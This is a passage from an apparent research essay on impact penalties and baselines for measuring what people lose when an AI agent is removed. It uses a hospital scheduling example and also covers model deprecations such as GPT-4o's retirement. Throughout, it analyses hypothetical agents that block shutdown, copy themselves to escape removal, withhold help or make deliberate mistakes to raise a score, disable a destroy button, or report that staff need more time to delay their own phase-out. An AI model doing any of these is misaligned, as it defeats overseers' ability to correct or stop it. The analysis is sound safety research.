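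Undoing old changes is worse than undoing recent ones. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, consider an agent that has already had a large effect, perhaps because its designers added the penalty late or because the task seemed worth it. Under this baseline, the agent should now reverse as much of that effect as it can, regardless of the damage. But other people will have made decisions based on the change, and the reversal does the most harm to those who have come to depend on the agent. Suppose the hospital closed its overflow ward because Agent A had freed up beds. Going back to the old schedule doesn't reopen the ward, so the patients end up worse off than if the hospital had never bought the agent.

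Some offsetting is good behaviour. In the 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues, an agent must open the front door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind knocks over a vase in the house. In the world where the agent stays in and does nothing, the door is shut and the vase stands, so this baseline gives the agent a reason to close the door behind it. Closing the door undoes something the agent did on the way to its goal, whereas putting the vase back on the belt undoes the goal itself. A rule against all undoing would therefore also prevent the agent from closing the door.

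### Paying for as long as the task stays done

Krakovna and colleagues suggest in the same paper that designers keep the baseline and change the task reward. The agent would receive 1 for every step on which the vase is whole, instead of a single reward for taking it off the belt. Keeping the vase safe for ten steps then scores 10 − 0.5 = 9.5, and putting it back loses most of that. They argue that this is a fair requirement because a designer ought to be able to describe what counts as having done the job, even though nobody can list everything that an agent should leave alone.

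For removal cost, this again requires λ to be below 1. The agent keeps the vase safe as long as the continuing reward for an intact vase is larger than the continuing penalty for it.

Lindner and colleagues accept that the change can prevent offsetting but see three drawbacks. One is that a reward large enough to stop the agent undoing its work may also make it maintain the finished state and ignore the side effects. For example, an agent that earns a reward for every hour the theatres are full might keep them full through a flu outbreak.

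Many tasks also have no finished state. In scheduling, for example, there is always another week to plan, and the agent receives its reward in small amounts as it works. The designer could reward good outcomes that persist, such as patients who can still walk a year later, but this requires a much fuller description of human value than "the vase is whole".

The remaining drawback is that rewarding the agent on every step gives it a new incentive to prevent shutdown, even though the scheme is meant to keep the off switch usable. An agent that has received a single reward for rescuing the vase gains nothing more by staying on, but one rewarded on every step loses its future rewards when somebody switches it off. A designer might reduce this incentive by continuing to reward the agent after shutdown if the vase stays whole. The agent would still have an incentive to stay on if it expected the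 vase to break in its absence, and Agent A is in roughly the same position with the schedule. Lindner and colleagues regard offsetting as unsolved and call for a new baseline.

Armstrong and Levinstein fix the penalty another way, by exempting the effect people want from the AI. In one design, an AI gives stock-market advice, and its owners announce a year later whether the advice made them rich. The penalty compares only worlds in which they announce that it did, so the AI isn't penalized for the wealth itself. The comparison world without the AI isn't absurd, because owners who pick one stock out of a thousand at random still have a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking the best performer.

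*low impact* argues that exemptions of this kind are hard to define. Suppose an AI paints every car pink and the designer exempts every consequence of the cars being pink. This exempts people noticing their cars, but it also exempts the self-replicating machines in the paint. Exempting benefits from removal cost has a simpler problem. Agent A's 360 units are all benefit, so the exemption leaves nothing to penalise.

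A designer can also restart the never-acted forecast from the present each time the agent earns a reward, so that the rescued vase becomes part of the baseline. This works if rewards are rare, but Agent A earns them every day. The forecast would restart daily and soon have little to do with a hospital that never bought an agent.

### What people would have done instead

The never-deployed world is a definite baseline only if we specify what people do in it. Armstrong and Levinstein note in a footnote that if the signal to turn on the AI fails to arrive, the people who built it will wonder what went wrong and probably just try again. The baseline world would then also contain the AI, slightly later than planned.

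The results may also depend on what the hospital would have bought instead of Agent A. Earlier figures assumed that it would have kept its old software. But suppose that, after turning Agent A down a year ago, the managers had ordered a rival product that took fifteen months to buy and approve. It would start work three months from now. If it delivered 125 units a month, the never-deployed total for the coming year would be 3 × 100 + 9 × 125 = 1,425 units. The benefit of Agent A would fall from 360 units to 135, and the dependence loss would rise from 105 to 330. The hospital would still lose 465 units by switching Agent A off today. An auditor's assumption about a purchase that never happened can therefore move 225 of the 360 units from benefit to dependence loss.

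An agent's removal cost can fall to zero if another AI would replace it. In a problem that *low impact* credits to Stuart Armstrong, two AIs have the same task, and each will take over all of it if the other fails. Each one reasons that the world would be much the same without it, so it counts its own impact as almost nothing, even though the two together may change a great deal. If the hospital kept an identical copy of Agent A on standby, the never-deployed total for either copy would be 1,560 and its removal cost would be 0, but the removal cost for both together would be 360.

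A measured loss of zero is correct if the hospital wants to know whether it can lose one copy. It is misleading if both copies run on the same company's servers or share the same fault, because they could fail together. An agent penalized for this loss could also build its own backup, so that removing either one would appear to cause no loss. An auditor should therefore treat agents that could fail together as one agent, and include any that the agent has created.

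The same difficulty appears in an objection to non-obstruction. The condition makes sense if people without the AI would be moderately good at achieving whatever they wanted. But they may well build another AI, aim it at too narrow a goal and achieve that goal extremely well. Suppose two goals, P and Q, look alike to them, and without this AI they would score 100 on Q and 40 on P. An AI that noticed the confusion could tell them about a plan that scores 99 on Q and 95 on P. They would surely like to hear about it, since they don't yet know which goal they want. A strictly non-obstructive AI can't tell them, because anyone who turned out to want Q would lose a point. It might even have to lock in the narrow outcome early, before they could regret it.

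A small tolerance solves the problem in this example. If the AI must leave people with at least 98% of what they could otherwise have achieved on each goal, it can speak up about P. But a tolerance lets losses build up, because the never-deployed world for each new AI includes all the earlier AIs. Twenty AIs that each reduced what people could achieve by 1% would all pass, but together they would reduce it by about 18%.

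A defender of non-obstruction can also take the comparison less literally. The comparison is meant to explain why people want an AI they can correct, and nobody has to compute it or build it into a machine. For that purpose, the baseline can leave out rival AIs and be either what people could manage by their own efforts over a month or so, or ordinary life earlier this century.

I think that is a reasonable answer for someone thinking about design, but an auditor needs a number.

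What the world would be like with this product switched off is a definite question, even if it is hard to answer, but imagining a world with no comparable AI also requires someone to decide which technologies count as comparable. If the auditor wants a fixed, moderate standard, such as 100 units a month, writing it down would be simpler than deriving it from an imaginary history.

### A forecast that gets worse with age

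On the day the hospital buys Agent A, describing the world where it is never deployed takes an ordinary forecast, but a year later it requires a claim about a past that didn't happen. Naiff and Goel similarly distinguish a baseline in which the agent never acted, which needs counterfactual reasoning, from one in which it stops acting from now on, which needs only a prediction.

One difficulty is making chance events turn out the same way in both worlds. In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues imagine an agent in a room where a person has a 10% chance of walking in and knocking over a vase. The agent shouldn't interfere if the person comes in, and shouldn't break the vase itself if they don't. Averaging over both possibilities doesn't produce this behavior, so the comparison world must have the person come in only if they do in the real one. A simulator can ensure this by replaying the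 same random numbers, but Krakovna and colleagues don't see how to do it outside one.

Armstrong and Levinstein give an opposing example. On election day, an AI serves a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits for breakfast, which leads the voter to choose the other candidate, and that one vote decides the election. The two worlds now differ enormously, yet it would be odd to call the breakfast a high-impact act, because nobody could have foreseen the result. They therefore look for differences that someone could predict. For the hospital, a sensible compromise is to give both worlds the large events that Agent A couldn't have influenced, such as a flu outbreak or a budget cut, and to average over everything else.

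Even then, small errors accumulate. Suppose the auditor can't tell whether the hospital without Agent A would have stayed at 100 units a month or risen by one unit each month. The two possibilities differ by 66 units in the first year after the purchase, 210 in the second, and 354 in the third, which is nearly the whole yearly benefit of 360. Comparison with hospitals that never bought the agent can narrow the range if they are similar enough, but such hospitals become harder to find as more of them buy one.

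## Comparing with switching the agent off now

An overseer deciding whether to switch off Agent A today can change only what happens next. They can't cancel last year's purchase or take back the benefit patients have already had, so they don't need to know how the hospital would have fared without the agent. The switch-off-now baseline therefore compares the hospital with the agent running to the same hospital after a switch-off, leaving in place everything the agent has already changed.

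Suppose a security team suspects a fault that would make the hospital lose 3,000 units over the coming year. The hospital loses 465 units if it switches off Agent A, so doing so is worthwhile if the chance of the fault is above 465/3,000, or 15.5%. It loses only 60 units if it switches off Agent B, which trained the staff and left behind good tools, so doing so is worthwhile if the chance is above 2%.

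The never-deployed baseline puts the loss from removal at 360 units for both agents, so the threshold is 12% for both. An overseer using this baseline would switch off Agent A at a 13% chance of a fault, giving up 465 units to avoid an expected loss of 390. They would keep Agent B at a 5% chance, accepting an expected loss of 150 units to avoid losing 60.

### Shutdown as the point of comparison

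*Human Control* builds its definitions on a similar comparison. U stands for the human's utility, and E for its expected value. A human is "vigilant" if they ask for shutdown whenever, on the information they have,

E[U] < E[U if the agent shuts down]

The left side minus the right side is the removal cost measured against the switch-off-now baseline. A vigilant overseer therefore asks for shutdown whenever that cost is negative, and may also ask at other times.

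An agent can obey every instruction and keep its overseer vigilant, and still avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. If switching it off would hurt enough, a well-informed overseer has no reason to ask. *Human Control* closes this loophole with a further condition, which it calls caution:

E[U if the agent shuts down] ≥ 0

Zero is some neutral level of utility. For the hospital, a natural choice is the 1,200 units it would have delivered over the year if it had never used an agent. Agent A leaves the hospital with 1,095 units after a switch-off, which is 105 below neutral, so it isn't cautious. Agent B leaves it with 1,500 units, so it is cautious. With this neutral level, an agent is cautious exactly when it causes no dependence loss.

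The result depends on starting the count today. If the count began on the day of deployment, the 360 units of benefit from Agent A's first year would more than offset the 105, and the agent would pass.

*Human Control* also changes the baseline for non-obstruction. For each goal, the earlier version used a world where nobody ever turned the AI on, while the new version uses shutdown. *Human Control* proves that an agent is non-obstructive under every change in people's goals and behaviour that leaves them vigilant if and only if it obeys and keeps them vigilant. Caution isn't needed for that result, so an indispensable agent can count as non-obstructive. The faulty version of Agent A would count because it does 45 units better than shutdown, even though the hospital would have been better off never buying it.

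### How lasting value raises the score

Let V(off) be total human value after a switch-off today. When it replaces V(never), the penalised score becomes

J = (1 − λ)V(on) + λV(off)

V(never) was a constant, but V(off) depends on what the agent has done. V(off) rises if the agent trains the staff and falls if it lets the old software decay. As long as λ is between 0 and 1, the agent scores higher both by helping people while it runs and by leaving them better able to manage without it.

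This is why, with λ at 0.5, Agent B scores 1,530 and Agent A scores 1,327.5. With this baseline, deleting the old software on its first morning also lowers Agent C's score. If the deletion made the hospital lose another 100 units after a switch-off, Agent C would score 50 less than Agent A.

The weight λ also sets the exchange rate between V(on) and V(off). Each unit of V(on) adds 1 − λ to the score and each unit of V(off) adds λ, so at λ = 0.5 the agent would give up one unit of help today to leave people one unit better off after a switch-off. At λ = 0.25 it would need to leave them three units better off. A designer can choose λ by asking how much daily output the hospital would give up for resilience.

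The penalty counts benefit and dependence loss in the same way. Of Agent A's 465-unit penalty, 360 units are benefit that nobody wants the agent to reduce.

Lowering the removal cost also reduces what the agent gains by staying on. If the score keeps counting human value after a switch-off, an agent that is switched off scores V(off), and one that stays on scores (1 − λ)C more, where C is the removal cost. Without a penalty, Agent A would gain 465 by staying on. At λ = 0.5, Agent A would gain 232.5 and Agent B only 30.

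In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) argue that an agent should have a reason to accept shutdown but no reason to shut itself down. The penalty achieves this only in part. An agent with a positive removal cost still scores higher by staying on when λ is below 1, and scores higher by getting itself switched off when λ is above 1. At λ = 1 it has no preference, but V(on) then drops out of the formula, so the agent has no reason to help anyone while it runs.

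Heitzig and Potham find a similar link between dependence and resistance in their 2025 analysis of an agent that maximises human power. In one example, a person can attain the equivalent of 100 goals with the agent's help and fewer without it. If the agent expects a 1 in 1,000 chance at each step of the person destroying it, it leaves the destroy button working only if the person could still attain about 92 goals alone. At a 1 in 100 chance, it disables the button however little the person would lose.

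### Withholding help to lower the cost

With λ at 1.5, the score becomes 1.5V(off) − 0.5V(on), so the agent loses half a point for every unit it delivers while running. Agent B scores 1.5 × 1,500 − 0.5 × 1,560 = 1,470. If it withholds the extra 60 units it provides while running, the hospital gets 1,500 units whether the agent is on or off. The removal cost is then zero and the score rises to 1,500, although patients lose 60 units and nobody gains anything.

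| Penalty weight λ | Agent A | Agent B | Agent B, withholding 60 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,560 | 1,560 | 1,500 |
| 0.5 | 1,327.5 | 1,530 | 1,500 |
| 1 | 1,095 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 1.5 | 862.5 | 1,470 | 1,500 |

If Agent B went further and cut the hospital's output to 1,400 units while it ran, leaving V(off) at 1,500, the removal cost would be −100 and the score 1,550. Treating negative costs as zero removes the reward for that extra harm but not the reward for withholding.

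A designer can end up above the threshold by accident. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent does its task, which appeared to work in their grid worlds. With removal cost, a designer who starts high may see a removal cost of zero and think the penalty has worked. Lindner and colleagues point out that λ often has to convert between units as well as set the strength of the penalty. If the hospital gave its agent one point for every ten units of value but counted the penalty in whole units, the agent would start to gain from withholding help at λ = 0.1.

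One way to avoid the threshold is to rewrite the penalty as a bonus. For any λ below 1, dividing J by 1 − λ leaves the ranking of policies unchanged and gives

V(on) + w × V(off), where w = λ / (1 − λ)

At λ = 0.5 the bonus weight w is 1, and at λ = 0.9 it is 9. The agent can't raise its score by helping less unless that leaves people better off after a switch-off, however large w becomes. The bonus also works better than the penalty when the task reward is something narrower than human value, such as full theatres. In that case the penalty gives the agent a reason to withhold any benefit that the task reward leaves out, even at a low λ, while the bonus doesn't lower the agent's score for providing benefits.

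*Human Control* proposes a constraint instead. Its algorithm maximises an ordinary reward over the policies that are obedient, cautious and certain to keep the human vigilant. If the neutral level is 1,200 units, Agent B meets the constraint by a margin of 300 units and gains nothing by withholding help. But it also gains nothing by leaving people with more than 1,200 units, so a designer who wants more lasting value than that would do better with the bonus.

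A more basic difficulty, which the paper acknowledges, is that vigilance and caution both refer to the human's true utility, and a designer who knew that utility could simply build an agent to maximise it. As a partial substitute for caution, the paper suggests impact measures that favour small or reversible effects. The bonus has the same difficulty, since someone has to estimate V(off) in terms of what people value.

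Even at a sensible weight, an agent can sometimes raise its score by withholding help. If it made occasional scheduling mistakes on purpose, the staff would have to check its work, which would keep them in practice. Suppose this left the hospital 40 units worse off while the agent ran and 60 units better off after a switch-off. At λ = 0.5, the agent's score would rise by 10. A monthly practice day might keep the staff in practice with less harm to the hospital, in which case the agent would score higher by proposing one, but the formula doesn't rule out the deliberate mistakes.

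### When stopping dead is a disaster

At the hospital, switching the agent off means the staff start planning the theatres themselves. Some agents can't stop so easily. *Human Control* gives the example of a system in charge of an electricity network, and Lindner and colleagues use a car on a motorway, which would crash if its agent were switched off. They add that a baseline in which the agent never acts doesn't always help. If the agent took over from a human driver, the car was already moving, so that baseline also ends in a crash.

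An unsafe baseline can distort the agent's choices even when the penalty weight is very low. Suppose a trip is worth 10 by motorway and 6 by back roads, and that stopping suddenly would lead to an outcome worth −1,000 on the motorway and −20 on the back roads. With λ at 0.01, the motorway scores 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −0.1, and the back roads score 0.99 × 6 − 0.01 × 20 = 5.74. The agent takes the back roads because of a switch-off that no sensible owner would order at motorway speed.

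The large loss from removing the agent is correct in one sense, because the car's computer could fail on the motorway. A designer may therefore want the agent to leave a longer gap to the car in front. But the weight on that outcome should then reflect how often computers fail, which is far less than once in a hundred trips.

When people choose to remove the agent, V(off) should describe a stop they would actually order. The car would pull over and wait for a driver, and the electricity system would hand each substation back to an operator. *Human Control* describes the ideal as an agent that stops influencing the world and returns control responsibly. Lindner and colleagues suggest that experts could write a default policy known to be safe, but this takes time and isn't always possible. They regard finding safe baselines for continuous control as an open problem that has to be solved before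 anyone can use impact penalties there.

A safe stop also depends on the system that carries it out. An overseer who removes an agent because it may be malicious can't rely on it to stop safely when asked. The designer could have a simpler system, which the agent can't alter, carry out the stop, and then measure what people lose with that system in charge. If no such system exists, an auditor should report the losses from both a sudden power cut and an orderly stop. If the handover takes weeks instead of minutes, the auditor should use the phase-out baseline.

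### Successors left running

The easiest way for an agent to raise V(off) may be to leave something running that does the same job. If Agent A puts a copy of itself on another department's computers, the measured loss from removing it falls to zero, as it did with the standby copy. Agent A then scores 1,560 at every λ, which is more than Agent B scores at λ = 0.5 after a year of training the staff. But if the overseer wants to remove Agent A because of a fault, the copy will have the same fault.

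*Human Control* addresses this by defining shutdown to require that any subagents stop too. Under that definition, V(off) for Agent A is 1,095 again, with or without the copy. The overseer still has to find every copy, and an agent may have passed its work to other companies' systems, which it didn't create and the hospital can't switch off. *Human Control* notes that researchers have given little attention to defining shutdown, although this becomes harder as systems become more advanced.

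The definition also has to allow for value that continues after the agent is gone. Agent B scores well partly because its tools keep working. A spreadsheet that staff fill in is clearly a tool, and a copy of the agent is clearly a successor, but a program that replans the theatres every night is harder to classify.

A useful test is whether the reason for removing the agent also applies to what it leaves behind. If the hospital drops Agent B because the licence is too expensive, the nightly program can stay. If the hospital no longer trusts the agent's code, V(off) should exclude everything the agent wrote that nobody has checked. Suppose unchecked tools account for 200 of Agent B's 300 units of lasting value. The loss from removal is then 60 units if the problem is price and 260 if it is trust.

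Whether an agent creates successors that people can't stop also depends on how it plans for shutdown. *Human Control* compares two methods. In one, utility indifference, the designer compensates the agent for being told to shut down, so that it neither seeks nor avoids the instruction. The agent then makes its early decisions as if the instruction will never come, so it has no reason to keep its subagents under control.

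Under causal indifference, the agent plans for a mixture of two worlds, one where people tell it to shut down and one where they don't, and ignores its influence over which one happens. It therefore prepares to obey, which includes not creating subagents that would refuse to stop. The penalised score J also mixes two worlds with fixed weights. But in the shutdown world, causal indifference scores only whether the agent shuts down, whereas J assumes the shutdown and scores how well people fare afterwards.

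### Why the current state is a different baseline

The switch-off-now baseline, V(off), is a forecast of what follows a switch-off, whereas a comparison against the current state uses a snapshot. The two are easy to confuse because both start from the world as the agent has already changed it.

The choice of baseline matters most when someone tries to switch the agent off. The hospital delivers 130 units a month today, so a penalty based on the current state penalizes the agent for any change from 130. Switching the agent off would reduce deliveries to 70 in the first month, a deviation of 60. The agent could keep the deviation at zero by blocking the shutdown, so the penalty gives it a strong reason to do so. With the switch-off-now baseline, if the agent lets people switch it off, the actual world matches the baseline and the penalty is zero.

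The incentive can be even stronger if the penalty measures what the agent itself could achieve, since an agent that is off can achieve nothing. The grid worlds of Turner and colleagues show how large this penalty can be. They compared each action with doing nothing at that step. Reaching the goal ended the episode, so the agent could no longer achieve any of the other goals used in the penalty. With their scaling, the penalty for finishing was exactly λ and the reward was 1, so the agent never finished its task when λ was above 1. If the baseline were the current state, being switched off would bring a penalty of about the same size.

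Turner and colleagues penalise gains in an agent's ability as well as losses, for a related reason. If doing nothing would lead to shutdown, an agent that hides from its overseers can do more than it could in the baseline world. A measure that counted only losses would not penalise hiding. Removal cost is positive when people are better off with the agent on, so it does penalise an agent that stays on. But it penalises an agent that hides from its overseers no more than one they have chosen to keep, so a designer who wants to prevent hiding needs a separate rule against it.

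### Planning as if the agent will fail

Heitzig and Potham suggest a way to discourage dependence without adding a penalty for it. Their agent maximises human power, and they would have it plan as if it might stop working or turn harmful at any time. The agent predicts the results of its actions with a world model, which the designer wraps in a layer that adds failures. At each step in the wrapped model, the agent has a chance δ of becoming defunct, for a while or for good, and a defunct agent takes only no-ops.

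An agent that plans this way has a reason to keep people capable, because their power after a failure is part of what it maximises. Suppose, for simplicity, that Agent A aims at human value and assumes a chance q that it will fail permanently today. The expected value over the year is

(1 − q)V(on) + qV(off)

This is the penalised score with q in place of λ. But q is a probability and can't exceed 1, so the agent never gains by withholding help just to narrow the gap between V(on) and V(off).

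In the full proposal, the failure can come at any step, so the agent does best by preparing people early and keeping them prepared. The designer fixes δ, so the agent can't make this assumed failure less likely by guarding its off switch. Heitzig and Potham's measure also gives extra weight to times when people have little power. A few months of very little power after a failure therefore count for more than in a plain average, which should make the agent more careful about letting people depend on it.

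The assumed chance of failure per step, δ, is set higher than 1 − γ, where γ is the weight the agent gives to the next step relative to the current one. With γ at 0.99, δ has to be above 1%. If failures are permanent, a δ of exactly 1% puts about half of the agent's total weight on the time after it has failed, roughly equivalent to λ = 0.5. The real failure rate is probably far lower. An agent that expects to last only about a hundred steps may also turn down long projects that people couldn't finish without it.

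For the harmful version, the designer similarly adds a marker to the world model that shows whether the agent is corrupt, and a chance δ′ at each step that it becomes permanently corrupt. In the corrupt states, the calculation reverses the sign of human power, so the model predicts an agent that tries to minimise it. The sign reverses again when the agent turns corrupt, so the uncorrupted agent still plans around how badly people would really fare. The calculation works only with a particular risk-aversion setting, which lets the agent calculate long-term power one step at a time.

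An agent that plans for its own corruption has reason to train the staff, avoid holding the only copy of a password, and leave people a switch that works without its cooperation. It might also have reason to leave the destroy button working, since the button would protect people if the agent turned harmful. Heitzig and Potham's analysis of the buttons doesn't include this possibility.

The proposal is still untested. Heitzig and Potham wrote in 2025 that assuming a defunct agent "will prevent" policies that make people depend on it too much, then changed this to "should prevent" in 2026. Their 2025 experiment instead tested whether a robot in a small grid world would learn to fetch a key and unlock a door for a person, which it did in all five training runs.

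The failure assumption also does not solve the problem of successors. An agent that expects to stop working can protect people by training them or by leaving a copy of itself running, and leaving a copy may be easier. The designer would have to remove that option by making every copy in the world model fail when the original does.

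## Comparing with a gradual phase-out

Organisations that retire an important system usually warn its users in advance. The phase-out baseline assumes they will do the same with an AI agent. It compares a world where the agent keeps running with one where its operator withdraws it over a stated period while people prepare to manage without it.

To specify this baseline, a designer has to state its length T, which runs from the announcement to the agent's last day, and a schedule for how much work the agent still does at each point. The designer also has to state what people do in the meantime, such as retraining, restoring the old tools or finding a substitute. The removal cost is then

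C(T) = V(on) − V(phased out over T)

If T is zero, nobody has time to prepare, so C(0) is the removal cost against the switch-off-now baseline.

### The price of abruptness

At the hospital, the removal cost over a year is 465 units for an overnight switch-off and 285 for a six-month phase-out. The difference of 180 units is the price of abruptness, and it has two parts:

180 = 105 + 75

The 105 is the dependence loss, which the phase-out avoids because the staff are back in practice before they have to work without the agent. The 75 is the extra value the agent provides during the phase-out, which is unrelated to preparation.

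A longer phase-out therefore lowers the measured removal cost even if nobody learns anything. Suppose the hospital announces that Agent A will be removed in six months, then runs it at full strength until the last day while the staff do nothing to prepare. The hospital delivers 130 units a month for those six months, then drops to 70 and recovers to 95 over the next six. Its total is 780 + 495 = 1,275 units, the same as for the gradual phase-out, so the removal cost is again 285.

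Counting losses over the twelve months after the phase-out ends distinguishes the two cases. The hospital that retrained its staff loses 30 units a month, or 360 in total, and the one that only postponed the problem loses 465. An auditor should report the loss after the agent is gone separately from the loss during the phase-out.

A phase-out baseline leaves out any dependence that people can undo within T, even if the phase-out is well run. Agent C deleted the hospital's old software, which added 100 units to the loss from an overnight switch-off. If the staff can reinstall the software within six months, the loss from phasing out Agent C is the same as for Agent A, apart from the work of reinstalling it. As a training penalty, this baseline gives an agent little reason to leave the old software alone, but it still discourages damage that takes longer than T to repair.

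### The case for planning the exit

Planned withdrawal is the normal way to retire a system. The US standards agency NIST warns that stopping AI systems irregularly or indiscriminately can increase an organisation's risk. It suggests a decommissioning policy that covers users' concerns, business continuity, systems that depend on the one being retired, and migration to a replacement. The Australian Digital Transformation Agency's *Decommission* likewise treats retirement as a stage in an AI system's life.

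If the hospital would only ever drop Agent A at the end of a contract, using an overnight switch-off as the baseline penalizes the agent for a shock that its owners would never cause. The managers can avoid that shock by planning ahead, so it seems unfair to count it against the agent.

Suppliers already publish values of T, the length of the phase-out. Under OpenAI's *Deprecations* policy, developers get at least six months' notice before the company retires a generally available model and at least three months for a specialised variant, but perhaps only two weeks for a preview model. A hospital that built its scheduling agent on a preview model can't count on a six-month phase-out, even if it planned for one.

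OpenAI has withdrawn GPT-4o twice, first abruptly and then with notice. It removed the model from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then reversed the decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some paying users had said they needed more time to move work such as creative ideation to another model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's warmth. The company then gave its newer models more personality and more ways to adjust it. On 29 January 2026 it announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, though business and education customers could keep it inside custom chatbots until 3 April.

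Users got 15 days' formal notice, but by then they had been able to try the replacements for about six months, knowing that the company had already removed the model once. The effective T was probably closer to six months.

OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, which suggests that most people had moved on. The loss from removing it could still have been large, because the people who stayed may have been those with the most to lose. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow, likely for good* (2026), OpenAI had restored the model only for paying subscribers. If the 0.1% counts free users too, the share among people who could choose GPT-4o was higher.

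Character.AI, a company whose users chat with artificial characters, gave notice and also planned a gradual reduction in access. On 29 October 2025 it announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by 25 November. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would first limit them to two hours a day and then lower the limit. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, confirms that the cut-off took effect on 25 November, so T was 27 days.

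The company was withdrawing the chats because of fears that they harmed children, which made a long delay hard to defend. But stopping could also do harm. In KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids in Wake of Chatbot Ban*, the bioethicist Jodi Halpern supported the ban but warned that some teenagers might feel as if their best friend had died, and that they could be vulnerable in the weeks afterwards. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a nonprofit, thought the daily limits were better than a sudden stop but wanted a slower reduction and more help from clinicians. These are expert warnings rather than measurements of what happened to the users. They show why T alone isn't enough to describe a phase-out, since 27 days with a counsellor may be easier than three months with a list of websites.

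### Emergencies and slow exits

An emergency may leave no time for a phase-out. If the hospital discovers tonight that Agent A is corrupting patient records, an overseer who stops it faces a loss of 465 units. A report that gives only the 285-unit figure understates the pressure to leave the agent running.

The organisations that recommend planning a removal also allow for urgent ones. OpenAI's notice periods don't apply if safety or compliance concerns require a faster retirement. NIST tells organisations to check that they have contingency processes for deactivating mission-critical AI. Its guidance, as reproduced by myctrl.tools, also covers removal when monitoring detects an impending risk that nobody can mitigate in time, and suggests backup systems to limit the disruption.

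If a designer penalises an agent only for what people would lose in a gradual phase-out, the agent has no reason to make an emergency stop easier. An overnight stop could become very harmful without any increase in the penalty, as long as people could recover over six months. But an off switch matters most in emergencies, when there isn't time for a six-month phase-out.

The agent may also be able to slow its own withdrawal. Agent A knows the theatre schedule better than anyone, so the managers might ask it to plan the handover, train the staff and report when the staff are ready. If the phase-out ends only then, an agent that gains by staying on has a reason to teach slowly or to report that the staff need more time. Stretching the steady decline from six months to twelve would lower the removal cost over the year from 285 units to 195. At a penalty weight of 0.5, the agent's score would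 rise by 45 without anyone becoming less dependent on it.

The hospital can prevent this by fixing T and the schedule before it deploys the agent, and by having someone else test the staff. Neither measure helps if the agent is malicious, because the agent knows during a phase-out how long it has left to act. In that case, the overseer should cut off its access at once, even if the staff aren't ready.

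### Whether skill comes back

The hospital example assumes that the staff recover by five units a month, no matter how long they have relied on the agent. Whether they would depends on how skill and reliance affect each other.

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model a person who does many similar tasks and can hand any of them to an AI. The person's skill, θ, runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfect work. The share of tasks they hand over is p, and the AI's skill is θₐ. Skill and delegation change together:

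rate of change of θ = θ(1 − θ) × [(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ]

rate of change of p = κp(1 − p) × [(1 − θ)² − (1 − θₐ)²]

In the first equation, the term (1 − p)(1 − θ) represents learning from practice, which is larger when people do more of the work themselves and have more left to learn. The term Δpθ represents forgetting, which grows with the share of the work they hand over and the skill they have to lose. Δ sets the strength of forgetting. The factor θ(1 − θ) keeps skill between 0 and 1 and makes it change slowly near either end.

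The second equation compares the person's expected error, (1 − θ)², with the AI's, (1 − θₐ)². The person hands over more to the AI when its error is smaller than theirs, and less when it is larger. The number κ sets how fast they adjust.

If the share of tasks a person delegates, p, is fixed, their skill settles at (1 − p)/(1 − p + Δp), wherever it started. With Δ = 2, skill settles at ⅔ for someone who always delegates a fifth of their tasks and at ⅓ for someone who always delegates half. If people instead adjust p in response to what they see, almost every starting point leads either to full skill with no delegation or to no skill with everything delegated.

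A boundary separates the starting points that lead to each outcome. For people with a skill of 0.4 using an AI with a skill of 0.5, with Δ at 2 and κ at 3, Huang and Vishnoi's approximation puts the boundary at a delegation share of about 24%. Someone who starts by delegating 20% of their tasks delegates a little more for a while, but still practises enough to overtake the AI, and then takes the work back. Someone who starts at 30% doesn't practise enough to overtake it. Because the AI is better, they delegate more, which erodes their skill and leaves them further behind. A better AI lowers the boundary, so even modest early delegation can lead to the low-skill outcome.

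Past the boundary, skill doesn't return by itself while the AI remains available. Removing the AI sets p to zero, so the forgetting term disappears and skill grows at the rate θ(1 − θ)², which is positive for anyone with some skill left. The model therefore predicts that people will eventually recover after a complete withdrawal, but slowly if they start from a low level. Under the model, reaching a skill of 0.8 takes 4.4 units of time from 0.5, 7.5 from 0.1 and 10 from 0.01. If recovery from 0.5 took six months, recovery from 0.1 would take about ten and from 0.01 nearly fourteen. A phase-out long enough for one hospital could therefore be much too short for another whose staff have less skill left.

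Under the model, if the hospital announces an end date but lets staff decide how much to use Agent A until then, staff past the boundary will keep handing over more work, and the phase-out will only postpone the shock. Even under an enforced schedule, skills may not improve at first. When Δ is 2, a scheduler with a skill of 0.5 improves only when the agent does less than a third of their work. If the schedule removes a sixth of the agent's work each month, their skill could keep falling for up to three months. It may be better to take a few schedulers off the agent completely, or to have them practise on old cases, than to reduce everyone's use a little at a time.

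Recovery also depends on what the agent does before it is withdrawn. In one variant, people learn by studying the AI's work. If that learning is as strong as forgetting, someone who delegates everything settles at half the AI's skill instead of at zero. Staff could therefore recover faster if the agent explains its schedules.

Huang and Vishnoi intend their model to describe patterns, not to forecast what will happen in a particular workplace. They chose the equations partly because they are tractable, but simulations of several variants produce the same two outcomes. They explain how to fit the model to records of delegated and unaided work, but demonstrate the method only on synthetic data. Trials have found that people do worse after losing an AI assistant, which is consistent with forgetting but doesn't establish that there is a boundary.

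The model is also optimistic, because anyone in it with a little skill becomes perfect after enough practice, and the hospital never loses its expertise. In a real hospital, the last experienced scheduler may retire. Sienicki and Sienicki, writing about whole societies, hold that delegation becomes permanent disempowerment only if people also lose every realistic means of restoring their influence. The hospital should similarly check that someone can still teach the job before it assumes that its staff will relearn it.

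### Choosing T

One way to choose T is by how long a safety decision could wait. Suppose the staff practise alongside Agent A while it runs at full strength, and a month of this practice restores as much skill as a month of working alone. Each month of waiting then gives the hospital another 30 units of benefit and reduces the dependence loss that remains when the agent stops.

Suppose also that the suspected fault would do 3,000 units of damage over a year, spread evenly at 250 units a month. Waiting another month is worthwhile if it gains more than 250 units multiplied by the probability that the fault is real.

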